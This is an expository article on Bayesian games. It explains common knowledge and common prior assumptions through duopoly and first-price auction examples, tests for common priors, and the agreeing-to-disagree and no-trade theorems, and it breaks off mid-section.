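# The common knowledge assumption in Bayesian games, and how to analyse a game when priors differ or are private

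## What a Bayesian game assumes its players know

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of people or organisations whose results depend on each other's choices and who lack some information about one another. Bidders at an auction do not know what the object is worth to their rivals, and a firm planning its output may not know a competitor's costs. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) introduced the model, and it is still economists' standard tool for such situations.

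The usual solution to a Bayesian game is an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own plan. Analysts normally compute it as if every player knew the probabilities of everyone's private information, knew that the others knew them, and so on without end. This is a lot to assume about two firms that may never have communicated. It also combines several assumptions, some of which matter more than others.

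### The parts of the model

In one example, two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs simultaneously. The market price is 40 minus their total output. Each firm's cost per unit is either 10 or 22, with equal probability and independently of the other firm's cost. Each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's. The numbers are illustrative; *Lecture # 2* (Larionov, 2024) solves a general version of this game.

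The two firms are the *players*. A player's *action* is what it actually does, such as making 11 units. Its *payoff* is what it tries to maximize, which here is profit. If a firm with a cost of 10 per unit makes 11 units while its rival makes 5, the price is 24 and the firm's payoff is (24 − 10) × 11 = 154.

A player's *type* is everything the player privately knows that matters to the game, including beliefs about the other players. In the simplest version of the duopoly, a firm's type is just its cost, low or high. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) point out in *Lecture 13* that private information need not affect payoffs directly. A firm that has read a confidential report on its rival is a different type from a firm with the same costs that has not read it.

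A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to each type, such as "make 11 units if the cost is low and 5 if it is high". The rule covers both costs, even though the firm knows its own, because the rival does not know which one applies and has to consider what the firm would do in each case.

An *interim belief* is what a player believes about the others' types after learning their own. In the duopoly, a firm of either type gives probability 1/2 to a low-cost rival. A *best response* is an action that maximises a player's expected payoff, given their interim belief and the others' strategies. Suppose firm 2 makes 11 units if its cost is low and 5 if its cost is high. Firm 1 then expects it to make 8 units on average. If firm 1 has the low cost and makes q units, its expected profit is (40 − 10 − 8 − q)q, or (22 − q)q, which is highest at q = 11. If it has the high cost, its expected profit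 is (10 − q)q, which is highest at q = 5.

So the rule of 11 and 5 is a best response to itself, and a pair of firms that both follow it is in *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*: a strategy for each player such that every type's action maximises its expected payoff, given its interim belief and the others' strategies. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, writes the condition as an inequality that must hold for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ:

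E[uᵢ(θ, sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(θ, aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ]

Here u is the payoff, s the strategies, θ any unknown facts that affect payoffs, and −i means "everyone except i". The expectation E uses only the interim belief of type tᵢ.

The last term, *common knowledge*, describes a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a classroom example. Every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Then one student tells the class that the instructor has warned him. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that the others know that he or she knows.

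### The endless chain of expectations

Harsanyi began with two players who know their own payoffs and are unsure of each other's. Player 1's choice depends on what player 1 believes about player 2's payoffs, which influence what player 2 does. Harsanyi called this belief a first-order expectation. But player 2's behaviour also depends on what player 2 believes about player 1's payoffs, so player 1 needs a second-order expectation, which is a belief about that belief. Player 1's third-order expectation is about what player 2 thinks player 1 thinks about player 2's payoffs. The sequence has no natural end. With n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones.

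Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress. Mathematicians can define the infinite sequences properly, but he expected any model that used them directly to be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

He got round it in two steps. First, he reduced every kind of ignorance about the rules to ignorance about payoffs. For example, a player may be unsure which actions an opponent has available. An action the opponent cannot take is equivalent, for the analysis, to one with a payoff so bad that the opponent would never take it.

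The second step is to replace the chain with a lottery. Harsanyi's example is two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances and of how much the other has found out about it. He supposed that four chance events take place before the firms choose. For each firm, one event determines its costs and financial resources, and another determines how much information it obtains about its rival. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of all four events, but each sees only the results of its own two, which make up its type.

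The new game resembles a card game in which everybody knows the deck and nobody sees the other players' hands. Game theorists call this complete but imperfect information. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, distinguishes it from incomplete information. The structure of the environment is common knowledge under complete but imperfect information, whereas incomplete information involves no common knowledge assumptions at all. Harsanyi's lottery turns a problem of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, and introduces the common knowledge assumption in doing so.

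A small change to the duopoly makes it clear how one distribution can do the work of an endless chain. Suppose the firms' costs tend to go together, perhaps because both buy the same raw material, and the lottery has these odds:

| | Firm 2 has low cost | Firm 2 has high cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low cost** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Firm 1 has high cost** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

A low-cost firm 1 reads its own row of the table and gives probability 3/4 to firm 2 having a low cost. A low-cost firm 2 would give probability 3/4 to firm 1 having a low cost, and a high-cost firm 2 would give it 1/4. Firm 1's second-order belief therefore puts probability 3/4 on firm 2 believing "3/4" and probability 1/4 on firm 2 believing "1/4". All higher-order beliefs follow from the table in the same way, so nobody has to write them down.

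The lottery need not be a real event. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls it a metaphor. Equilibrium analysis treats the players as if they had started out equally ignorant and then learned their types, but nobody supposes that they did. Harsanyi thought it unrealistic that a player should exist before knowing his own attributes, and he offered other ways to picture the game. In one of them, which came from the economist Reinhard Selten, every type is a separate player who picks an action, and the lottery then decides which of these players are active. The duopoly becomes a game with four players, two for each firm. Selten's version is very useful because it also works when no single distribution fits everybody's beliefs, as Harsanyi noted in a footnote.

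### Three assumptions that analysts run together

When an analyst writes that "the players have a common prior", the phrase often covers three different claims.

- **(a) Same prior.** All players have the same probability distribution over types, and each player's interim belief follows from it by conditioning on that player's own type.
- **(b) Known beliefs.** The interim belief that goes with each type is common knowledge.
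- **(c) Same equilibrium.** The players expect one another to play the same equilibrium.

Each can fail while the others hold.

Players can have different priors that are common knowledge. For example, firm 1 might believe the table above, while firm 2 believes that the costs are independent and gives each of the four cells probability 1/4. No single distribution could produce both sets of beliefs. If firm 2's cost carries no information about firm 1's, as firm 2 believes, then firm 1's cost carries none about firm 2's, but firm 1 believes that it does. The game still has an equilibrium, in which firm 2 makes 11 units at low cost and 5 at high cost, while firm 1 makes 10.25 and 5.75. A low-cost firm 1 expects a rival output of 3/4 × 11 + 1/4 × 5 = 9.5, so its best output is half of 40 − 10 − 9.5, which is 10.25.

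That calculation did not require the firms to agree, which is why Manea can define equilibrium from the interim beliefs alone and treat a common prior as an extra property that a game may have. In the abstract of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi also distinguishes consistent games, which have a common prior, from inconsistent games, which do not. He recommends a consistent model unless there are special reasons against it, but extends the theory to inconsistent games too.

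A player can also choose wrongly because it is mistaken about another player's beliefs, even if both have the right odds on costs. Suppose costs are again independent with even odds, and both firms hold these odds. Firm 1, however, wrongly believes it is common knowledge that firm 2 puts the chance of firm 1 having the low cost at 90 percent. Firm 1 therefore expects firm 2 to be cautious, making 9.4 units at low cost and 3.4 at high cost. It responds by making 11.8 units at low cost and 5.8 at high cost, instead of the equilibrium quantities of 11 and 5. The mistake lowers a low-cost firm 1's expected profit by only about half a percent, but the loss can be much larger in other games, so it is worth calculating.

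Under the known-beliefs assumption, players know which belief goes with each of a rival's types, but not necessarily which belief the rival holds. When both firms accept the table of related costs, firm 2 cannot tell whether firm 1 gives probability 3/4 or 1/4 to a low-cost rival, because it does not know firm 1's cost. If firm 2 is also unsure which belief goes with which cost, the analyst can make the belief part of the type. Harsanyi's definition allows for this, since a player's type includes whatever the others do not know about his probabilities as well as his payoffs. Suppose firm 2 is unsure whether firm 1 believes the costs are related or independent. Firm 1 then has four types instead of two, one for each pairing of a cost with a belief. The analyst must specify how likely firm 2 thinks each type is and assume that these probabilities are common knowledge. The larger model is more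 realistic, but it still relies on a common knowledge assumption, now about firm 2's beliefs about firm 1's beliefs.

Battigalli treats common knowledge of the game as something "we assume informally", outside the formal definition. He adds that in economic models it is often unclear whether a type represents only private information or also beliefs that go beyond it. Anyone judging a finished analysis should settle this early, because if a firm's type is only its cost, the model cannot represent uncertainty about what a firm with a given cost believes.

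The assumption that players play the same equilibrium can fail even when there is no private information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Chicken, in which each of two players either yields or holds out. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 4. If both hold out, each gets 0. Each player has only one type, so the players trivially share a prior and know each other's beliefs about types. Let α be the probability that a player assigns to the other yielding. The expected payoff is 3α + 2(1 − α), or α + 2, from yielding and 4α from holding out, so holding out is better whenever α is above 2/3. If both players are that optimistic, both hold out and get 0. Each acts rationally given their own belief, and this can happen even when the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge.

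Chicken has two equilibria in which one player yields for certain and the other holds out, and the players cannot work out which to expect from common knowledge of the game and of rationality alone. Traditional equilibrium analysis, as Battigalli describes it, supposes that each player can somehow "divinate" the others' decision rules. A 1988 result by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also assumes that the players' probabilities for each other's actions are common knowledge. In a two-player game, common knowledge of rationality then holds exactly when those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

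To reason their way to a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, players must know each other's beliefs (b) and expect the same equilibrium (c), but an analyst can define and compute one without a shared prior (a). Showing that a player does not know what the others believe is therefore a more serious objection than showing only that the players' priors differ, which does not invalidate the equilibrium.

In *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1996) consider players who correctly predict each other's strategies but disagree about the odds of the chance move. They find this hard to justify as the result of experience, because observations good enough to teach players the strategies will tend to teach them the odds as well. Dropping the shared prior can therefore make it harder to defend the expectation that players will reach a common equilibrium.

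### The order of work

It makes sense to solve the game first as if everyone knew the prior, since this is the easiest case and gives a benchmark. The analyst then writes down each type's interim belief and tests whether one prior could produce them all. If none could, or if the players do not know each other's priors, the analyst solves the game again with differing priors or a longer list of types. Finding an equilibrium can be difficult in large games, and games like Chicken have several, so the analyst has to choose among them. The analyst also needs to check whether any prediction holds up under small doubts about what the players believe about one another. If it does not, or if nobody can defend a prior, some methods predict play without a prior, and others advise a single player, who needs a forecast of the opponents' play but not an equilibrium. When the same game is played many times,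 past play may reveal how the types are distributed.

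## Solving a game when everyone knows the prior

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. *Auctions* (2015), a textbook chapter, notes that auction houses sometimes sell this way, and that defence companies compete for US federal contracts under the reverse rule, where the lowest qualified bid wins. A higher bid wins more often but earns less profit when it wins, and the best bid depends on what the rivals will bid.

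The simplest version has two bidders. Their values for the object are independent and uniform on [0,1], meaning that every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bidder's type is their value. A bidder with value v who wins with a bid of x earns v − x, a loser earns nothing, and a coin toss settles ties. Both bidders are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected profit. All of this is common knowledge.

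### Two equal bidders

Suppose the rival follows some rule b, under which bids rise with value. Let φ be the inverse of that rule, so that φ(x) is the value at which the rival would bid x. A bid of x then wins if the rival's value is below φ(x). Because the rival's value is uniform on [0,1], the probability of this is simply φ(x), and the expected profit is

(v − x) φ(x)

To find the best bid, differentiate with respect to x and set the result to zero:

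(v − x) φ′(x) − φ(x) = 0

The first term is the gain from winning more often, and the second is the cost of paying more when the bidder would have won anyway.

Now require the bidder to follow the same rule as the rival, so that the best bid x is b(v). Then φ(x) = v and φ′(x) = 1/b′(v), and the condition becomes

v b′(v) + b(v) = v

The left side is the derivative of v·b(v), so v·b(v) equals v²/2 plus a constant. The constant is zero, because v·b(v) is zero when v is zero. Dividing by v gives

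b(v) = v/2

Each bidder bids half their value. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, which follows the same steps, warns that most such differential equations, unlike this one, have no closed-form solution.

Setting a derivative to zero only produces a candidate, so the answer is worth checking. Against a rival who bids half their value, a bid of x up to 0.5 wins with probability 2x and earns 2x(v − x) on average, which is highest at x = v/2. A bid of 0.5 is already certain to win, so bidding more only raises the price. A bidder with value 0.8 expects 0.32 from bidding 0.4, but only 0.30 from bidding either 0.3 or 0.5. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, prove the result with this check alone, which is quicker if you can guess the answer.

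The two firms choosing output could each respond to the rival's average output because the rival's output affected their profit linearly. That shortcut fails in this auction, and MIT OpenCourseWare calls using it in other games a common mistake. The rival's average bid is 0.25, so a bidder who responded to the average would bid just over 0.25 and expect to win every time. But that bid wins only half the time, so a bidder with a value of 0.8 earns about 0.275, well short of 0.32.

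### More bidders and other distributions

With n bidders, a bid has to beat n − 1 rivals. Let G(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and suppose it is the same for everyone. *Auctions* finds the equilibrium by letting a bidder with value v choose which value z to imitate. Bidding b(z) wins if all the rivals have values below z, so the expected profit is

(v − b(z)) G(z)ⁿ⁻¹

In equilibrium the bidder does best by imitating their own value. Setting the derivative to zero at z = v and solving gives, for values that start at 0,

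b(v) = [∫₀ᵛ z (n − 1) G′(z) G(z)ⁿ⁻² dz] / G(v)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the average of the highest rival value, given that it is below v. So a bidder assumes that their own value is the highest and bids what they would then expect the next-highest value to be. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026), when the density of values is continuous and positive, this is the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same rule and bids never fall as values rise.

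If the distribution is G(v) = v^q on [0,1], the integral has a simple answer:

b(v) = q(n − 1)v / (q(n − 1) + 1)

The uniform distribution has q = 1, and a larger q makes high values more likely. Two uniform bidders bid 1/2 of their value, and five bid 4/5. Two bidders with q = 2 bid 2/3 of their value, just as three uniform bidders do, because the fraction depends only on the product q(n − 1). Overestimating q therefore distorts an analyst's predicted bids in the same way as counting too many bidders.

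### Where the assumptions enter

In the two-bidder derivation, a bidder uses their own belief about the rival's value to write the chance of winning as φ(x). A bidder who thought the rival's value had distribution function v² would write φ(x)² instead. The bidder doesn't need to know what anyone else believes for this step.

The first step relies on the expectation that both bidders play this equilibrium, since the bidder supposes that the rival follows the rule b. The auction's rules don't require the rival to do so.

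The rival's belief about the bidder is harder to spot. It enters when the analyst replaces x with b(v), which gives both bidders the same rule. The rival's rule must be a best response to the rival's belief about the bidder, so it matches the bidder's rule only if the rival also thinks the bidder's value is uniform on [0,1]. The rival has a separate equation containing that belief, but the two equations are identical here, so the analyst writes only one.

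Common knowledge lets each bidder solve both equations. *Auctions*, part of the literature on advising one player rather than solving for all, gives a justification it considers more natural. Its bidder, Bonnie, believes that her rival Clyde draws his value from a certain distribution and that he has a certain belief about hers. She solves the same equations and gets the same bid. However, Clyde's rule solves those equations only if he also knows what Bonnie believes about his value, so she has to assume that he does. The advantage is that these things only need to be true in Bonnie's opinion.

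*Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2000) keeps the known prior in the same two-bidder game but does not assume that bidders expect equilibrium play. Bidders are rational, expect any positive bid to have some chance of winning, and are certain that their rival reasons the same way. Otherwise, they may expect the rival to use any bidding rule.

Under these assumptions nobody bids as much as their value. At worst, then, a bidder faces a rival who bids almost their full value, and bidding v/2 against that rival still earns about v²/4 on average. No bidder will therefore bid more than v − v²/4, because such a bid would earn less than v²/4 even if it were certain to win. For a value of 0.8 this ceiling is 0.64, and repeating the argument lowers it only to about 0.62. Repeating it never rules out any positive bid below the equilibrium bid of 0.4.

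The prediction of exactly 0.4 therefore depends on bidders expecting each other to play the equilibrium. Battigalli and Siniscalchi also doubt that experience would teach bidders to expect this, because they can usually see past bids but not the values behind them.

### A stronger and a weaker bidder

Now let the weaker bidder's value be uniform on [0,1] and the stronger bidder's uniform on [0,2], and let both know this. The bidders no longer share a rule, so the analyst has to write both equations. Let φ₁ be the inverse of the weaker bidder's rule and φ₂ the inverse of the stronger bidder's. Their expected profits from a bid of x are

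weaker: (v − x) φ₂(x)/2

stronger: (v − x) φ₁(x)

The weaker bidder's chance of winning uses the weaker bidder's belief about the stronger, and the other line uses the reverse belief. Differentiate each line, set it to zero, and replace v with the value at which that bidder bids x:

(φ₁ − x) φ₂′ = φ₂

(φ₂ − x) φ₁′ = φ₁

The 1/2 has cancelled out, so the two ranges of values do not appear in these equations. They affect the solution through the highest bids. Both bidders must have the same highest bid, since a bidder whose highest bid exceeded the rival's could lower it and still be sure of winning. If this shared highest bid is B, then φ₁(B) = 1 and φ₂(B) = 2.

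Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solved the auction for any two uniform distributions. Their first step is to add the two equations and integrate, which in this case gives

φ₁φ₂ = x(φ₁ + φ₂)

At the highest bid this becomes 1 × 2 = B(1 + 2), so B = 2/3.

Using the same relation to eliminate φ₂ leaves x²φ₁′ = φ₁(φ₁ − x), whose solutions have the form φ₁ = 2x/(1 + kx²). With k = 0 this is the rule of bidding half one's value. To make φ₁(2/3) equal 1, k has to be 3/4. The inverse rules are then φ₁ = 8x/(4 + 3x²) and φ₂ = 8x/(4 − 3x²), which Kaplan and Zamir credit to Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik (1967), in *Toward a Study of Bidding Processes, Part IV*. Solving each for the bid gives

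weaker: b₁(v) = (4 − 2√(4 − 3v²)) / (3v)

stronger: b₂(v) = (2√(4 + 3v²) − 4) / (3v)

At their highest values, the weaker bidder bids (4 − 2)/3 and the stronger bids (8 − 4)/6. Both equal 2/3, as they should.

Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, explain why the stronger bidder bids less than half their value and the weaker bidder bids more than half. They start from what would happen if both bid half. A stronger bidder with value 2 would bid 1, but could bid 0.5 and still win every time, because the weaker bidder never bids above 0.5. Such cuts narrow the range of the stronger bidder's bids, so a small increase in the weaker bidder's bid now adds more to their chance of winning, and the weaker bidder bids higher.

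This equilibrium is unique if nobody bids above their own value. Kaplan and Zamir, in *Multiple equilibria in asymmetric first-price auctions*, show that without this condition there are other equilibria, which may have a different winner and price. Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory*, notes that first-price auctions with unequal bidders generally have no closed-form solution, so analysts usually have to compute the bids numerically.

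### What the known prior does to one bid

A bidder with a value of 1 could be in any of four situations, depending on the two ranges. The table gives the equilibrium bid in each when both beliefs are common knowledge.

| | Rival believes bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] | Rival believes bidder's value is uniform on [0,2] |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder believes rival's value is uniform on [0,1]** | 0.50 | 0.43 |
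| **Bidder believes rival's value is uniform on [0,2]** | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Across each row, the bidder's value and belief about the rival's value stay the same. Only the rival's belief about the bidder changes, and the bid falls from 0.50 to 0.43 or from 0.67 to 0.50. In the bottom row, a rival who knows that the bidder's value cannot exceed 1 never bids above 2/3. A rival who thinks it could be as high as 2 bids up to 1, and a bidder with value 1 would make no profit by matching that top bid.

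In this example, the bid rises to 0.67 only because the bidder expects the rival to bid less. Suppose the bidder learns that the rival's values go up to 2, but expects the rival to keep bidding half of them. A bid of x then wins with probability x and earns x(1 − x) on average, which is still highest at 0.50.

If the weaker bidder has value 1, overlooks this and still bids 0.50 while the stronger rival plays the equilibrium, the weaker bidder's chance of winning falls from certainty to 62 percent. Expected profit falls from 0.333 to 0.308, a loss of about 8 percent. A stronger bidder with value 1 who bids 0.50 instead of 0.43 loses only about 2 percent.

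Because the bidders know which of them is stronger, the object can also go to the one who values it less. A weaker bidder with value 0.8 bids about 0.46 and beats any stronger bidder whose value is below 1.11. Maskin and Riley show that, under fairly general conditions, stronger bidders therefore prefer an open auction with rising bids, in which the bidder with the higher value always wins. They report that local firms in the Pacific Northwest successfully lobbied for timber to be sold that way. This fits the theory, although incumbents could also prefer open auctions because collusion is easier in them.

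The seller, however, does better with sealed bids. For values on [0,1] and [0,2], Maskin and Riley calculate an expected revenue of 0.459 from sealed bids and 0.417 from an open auction. Bidders in the open auction don't need to know anything about each other, since each stays in until the price reaches their value. The sealed-bid figure depends on the bidders knowing each other's range. If neither realised that the ranges differed, and both therefore bid half their value, the seller would receive 0.54 on average.

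## Testing whether the players' beliefs can share a prior

In the duopoly and the auction, the players' beliefs followed from the prior. Analysts often have to start with the beliefs instead. They may have asked each firm what it thinks of its rival, or guessed what each type would believe, and they need to know whether a single prior could produce all of these beliefs.

### The test

Suppose again that each of the two firms has a low or a high cost. A type's odds on a low-cost rival are the probability it assigns to a low-cost rival divided by the probability it assigns to a high-cost one. A firm's cross-ratio is its odds when its own cost is low divided by its odds when its own cost is high. If every probability is positive, a common prior exists exactly when the two firms have the same cross-ratio.

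To see why, suppose a prior gives these probabilities to the four combinations of costs:

| | Firm 2 has low cost | Firm 2 has high cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low cost** | a | b |
| **Firm 1 has high cost** | c | d |

Firm 1 takes its odds from the rows, which give a/b at low cost and c/d at high cost. Firm 2 takes its odds from the columns, which give a/c and b/d. Both firms therefore have the same cross-ratio, ad/bc.

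Suppose firm 1, whatever its own cost, gives probability 3/4 to its rival having the same cost. Its odds on a low-cost rival are 3 when its own cost is low and 1/3 when its own cost is high, so its cross-ratio is 9. If firm 2 also gives 3/4, its cross-ratio is 9, and the common prior is the earlier table of related costs, with 3/8 for each pair of equal costs and 1/8 for each pair of different costs. If firm 2 gives 2/3 instead, its odds are 2 and 1/2, so its cross-ratio is 4. No common prior exists in that case because the two cross-ratios differ.

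The analyst can find the prior by working around the table one cell at a time, starting with a weight of 1 for the both-low cell. A low-cost firm 1 thinks a match is three times as likely as a mismatch, so the cell to the right gets 1/3. A high-cost firm 2 thinks the same, so the both-high cell gets 1, and a high-cost firm 1 then gives the last cell 1/3. The beliefs of a low-cost firm 2 give the first cell a weight of 1, which matches the starting weight. Dividing each weight by the total, 8/3, gives the prior. If firm 2 instead assigns probability 2/3 to a match, the weights are 1, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/9, and the last step gives the first cell 4/9 instead of 1, so the firms' beliefs can't share a prior.

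In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) prove a version for any number of players and types. A common prior exists if every route from one state to another gives the same ratio of weights. They credit the idea to Harsanyi and its extension to José Rodrigues-Neto. For two players with m and n types, only (m − 1)(n − 1) blocks of four cells need checking, so a game between two firms with three cost levels each has four conditions. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that a two-player game of this kind has at most one common prior.

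Zero probabilities need a separate check. If one player's type assigns probability zero to a rival's type, but the rival's type assigns positive probability to the first, no common prior that gives both types positive probability can produce these beliefs.

The same reasoning works for continuous types. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, give an example in which a player of type t believes that the other's type is normally distributed with mean rt. Both players use the same r, which is between 0 and 1, but player 1's belief has variance σ₁² and player 2's has variance σ₂². Any common prior must equal player 1's belief about t₂ times some density for t₁, and also player 2's belief about t₁ times some density for t₂. Take logarithms and differentiate once with respect to each type. The densities of the single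 types drop out, which leaves

r/σ₁² = r/σ₂²

So the variances must be equal. If both are σ², there is a common prior in which the types are jointly normal with correlation r and each has variance σ²/(1 − r²). A modeller who makes one player more confident than the other, and changes nothing else, has therefore dropped the common prior, perhaps without noticing. If the players also use different values of r, the condition becomes r₁/σ₁² = r₂/σ₂², so unequal variances can sometimes be consistent with a common prior.

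### A bet that everyone wants

If the firms' beliefs fail the test, somebody could sell them a bet. Suppose firm 1 gives probability 3/4 to a match and firm 2 gives it 2/3. Firm 2 agrees to pay firm 1 one unit if their costs match, and firm 1 agrees to pay firm 2 2.5 units if they do not. Firm 1 expects to gain

3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2.5 = 0.125

and firm 2 expects to gain

1/3 × 2.5 − 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.167

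These figures are the same whether a firm's cost is low or high, so a firm reveals nothing about its cost by accepting. Both firms would accept any payment between 2 and 3 units for a mismatch. If both firms thought a match had probability 3/4, firm 1 would want to pay less than 3 and firm 2 to receive more than 3, so they could not agree. The bet is only a way to test the firms' beliefs, since real firms could not settle it without proving their costs to each other.

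Suppose there are finitely many states and the players care only about expected money. A bet specifies a payment to each player in each state, and the payments add up to zero in every state. A common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which every type of every player expects to gain. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, credits this general theorem to Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg, who proved it independently.

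One direction is easy to prove. If there is a common prior, averaging each player's expected gain over that player's types, using the prior, gives the player's expected payment under the prior. Since these expected payments are all taken under the same distribution, they add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

The other direction uses geometry. A player's interim beliefs fit many priors, which differ only in how likely they make each of the player's own types. All of firm 1's priors put 3/4 on a match and all of firm 2's put 2/3 on it, so the two sets of priors do not overlap. Whenever two such sets do not overlap, a standard theorem about convex sets guarantees that some list of payments, which serves as the bet, has a positive average under every prior in one set and a negative average under every prior in the other.

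The theorem has to be applied carefully to infinite models. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces*, Simon (2000) constructed an infinite model with four people whose beliefs all come from a common prior, although no common prior exists on any set of states that is common knowledge among them.

Samet's *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (1996) gives a test that does not involve bets. Firm 1 states its expectation of an uncertain quantity, firm 2 states what it expects firm 1's answer to be, firm 1 states what it expects firm 2's answer to be, and so on. The answers converge to a single number. A common prior exists exactly when starting with firm 2 instead leads to the same number for every quantity. Samet assumes that there are finitely many states, that probabilities are positive, and that the states cannot be divided into groups such that the players always know which group they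 are in. If they can be, each group needs its own test.

The table applies this procedure to the event that both costs are low, when firm 1 says 3/4 and firm 2 says 2/3. Each cell gives the low-cost type's answer, then the high-cost type's answer.

| | Starting with firm 1 | Starting with firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer** | 0.750, 0 | 0.667, 0 |
| **Second answer** | 0.500, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.167 |
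| **Third answer** | 0.438, 0.313 | 0.389, 0.278 |
| **Limit** | 0.375 | 0.333 |

The limits differ, so there is no common prior. If both firms said 3/4, both limits would be 0.375, the prior probability that both costs are low.

With two players, the limits are useful even when they differ from each other. Hellman shows that the limits define one prior for each player, and that the distance between these priors limits how far the players can knowingly disagree. In the example, firm 1's prior puts 3/4 on a match and firm 2's puts 2/3. The analyst learns more from this gap of 1/12 than from a pass or fail result.

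### Why people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved the best-known consequence of a common prior in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they are based on different information.

The proof is another averaging argument. Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1's probability for the event is q₁ and person 2's is q₂. Then person 1 would assign the event probability q₁ after any information that is possible given what the two commonly know. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior, is therefore q₁, and it equals the prior probability of the event given what they commonly know. By the same argument for person 2, this prior probability is also q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

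Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people think every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, a single exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They then have to keep announcing their revised probabilities until they agree.

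Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Person 1 learns only whether the state is in {α, β} or {γ, δ}, and person 2 learns only whether it is δ. If the true state is α, person 1 gives the event {α, δ} probability 1/2 and person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can disagree because person 2 thinks the state might be γ, in which case person 1 would not know whether person 2's number was 1/3 or 1.

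The theorem can show that some beliefs have no common prior, but it does not detect every such case. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, discuss an example by the economist Faruk Gul. Person 1 knows whether it is raining. Person 2 gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and person 1 thinks these equally likely whatever the weather. Person 1's cross-ratio is 1 and person 2's is 2/3, so there is no common prior. Yet there is no event on which their disagreement is common knowledge, because person 1's probability for rain is 0 or 1 and person 2 does not know which.

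Their disagreement concerns the value of a particular asset:

| | Person 2 gives rain 0.4 | Person 2 gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | pays 0 | pays 0.22 |
| **No rain** | pays 0.20 | pays 0.02 |

Person 1 expects 0.11 from it in either weather, and person 2 expects 0.12 with either belief, so both would be happy to trade it at 0.115, with person 2 buying. An analyst who compares only the probabilities of events can therefore miss an inconsistency that the cross-ratio reveals.

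### Trade without new reasons to trade

The no-trade theorem applies the same logic to markets. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers risk-averse traders who have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, and who then receive private information. It shows that this information alone can never lead them to agree on a further trade. If a seller is willing to sell at some price, the buyer has to consider what the seller knows, and with a common prior it cannot be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain. The theorem does not rule out trade for other reasons, such as insurance.

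*Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) gives a simple case where the common prior assumption fails. Player 1 owns an asset worth either 1 or 2. Neither player has any private information, but player 1 thinks the lower value has probability 2/3, and player 2 thinks it has probability 1/3. Player 1 therefore values the asset at 4/3 and player 2 values it at 5/3. Both players can see that they would each gain from a sale at 3/2.

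The betting theorem is the converse of the no-trade theorem for risk-neutral players. Morris (2024) notes that he called the risk-neutral case "no betting" in his earlier work, and that "no trade" is now the standard name for it too.

The enormous volume of speculative trading is not enough to show that traders' priors differ, because a different assumption may have failed. Hellman thinks differing priors may be part of the explanation, but lists other possible explanations, including errors, limits on people's reasoning, and a lack of common knowledge.

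### How much a common prior rules out

Two results seem to conflict on how demanding the common prior assumption is. According to Hellman and Samet, almost no beliefs satisfy it, while Lipman's result implies that violations are nearly impossible to detect.

Hellman and Samet fix the list of types and vary the beliefs attached to them. If at least two players have two or more types each, and the players rule out no combination of types, the beliefs that share a prior form a "nowhere dense" set. This means that arbitrarily close to any beliefs that share a prior, there are beliefs that don't, and sufficiently small changes to those beliefs won't produce a common prior. The result is plausible because a prior has fewer free numbers than the interim beliefs it would have to generate. For two firms with two types each, the interim beliefs have four free numbers and the prior has three. With ten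 types each, the counts are 180 and 99.

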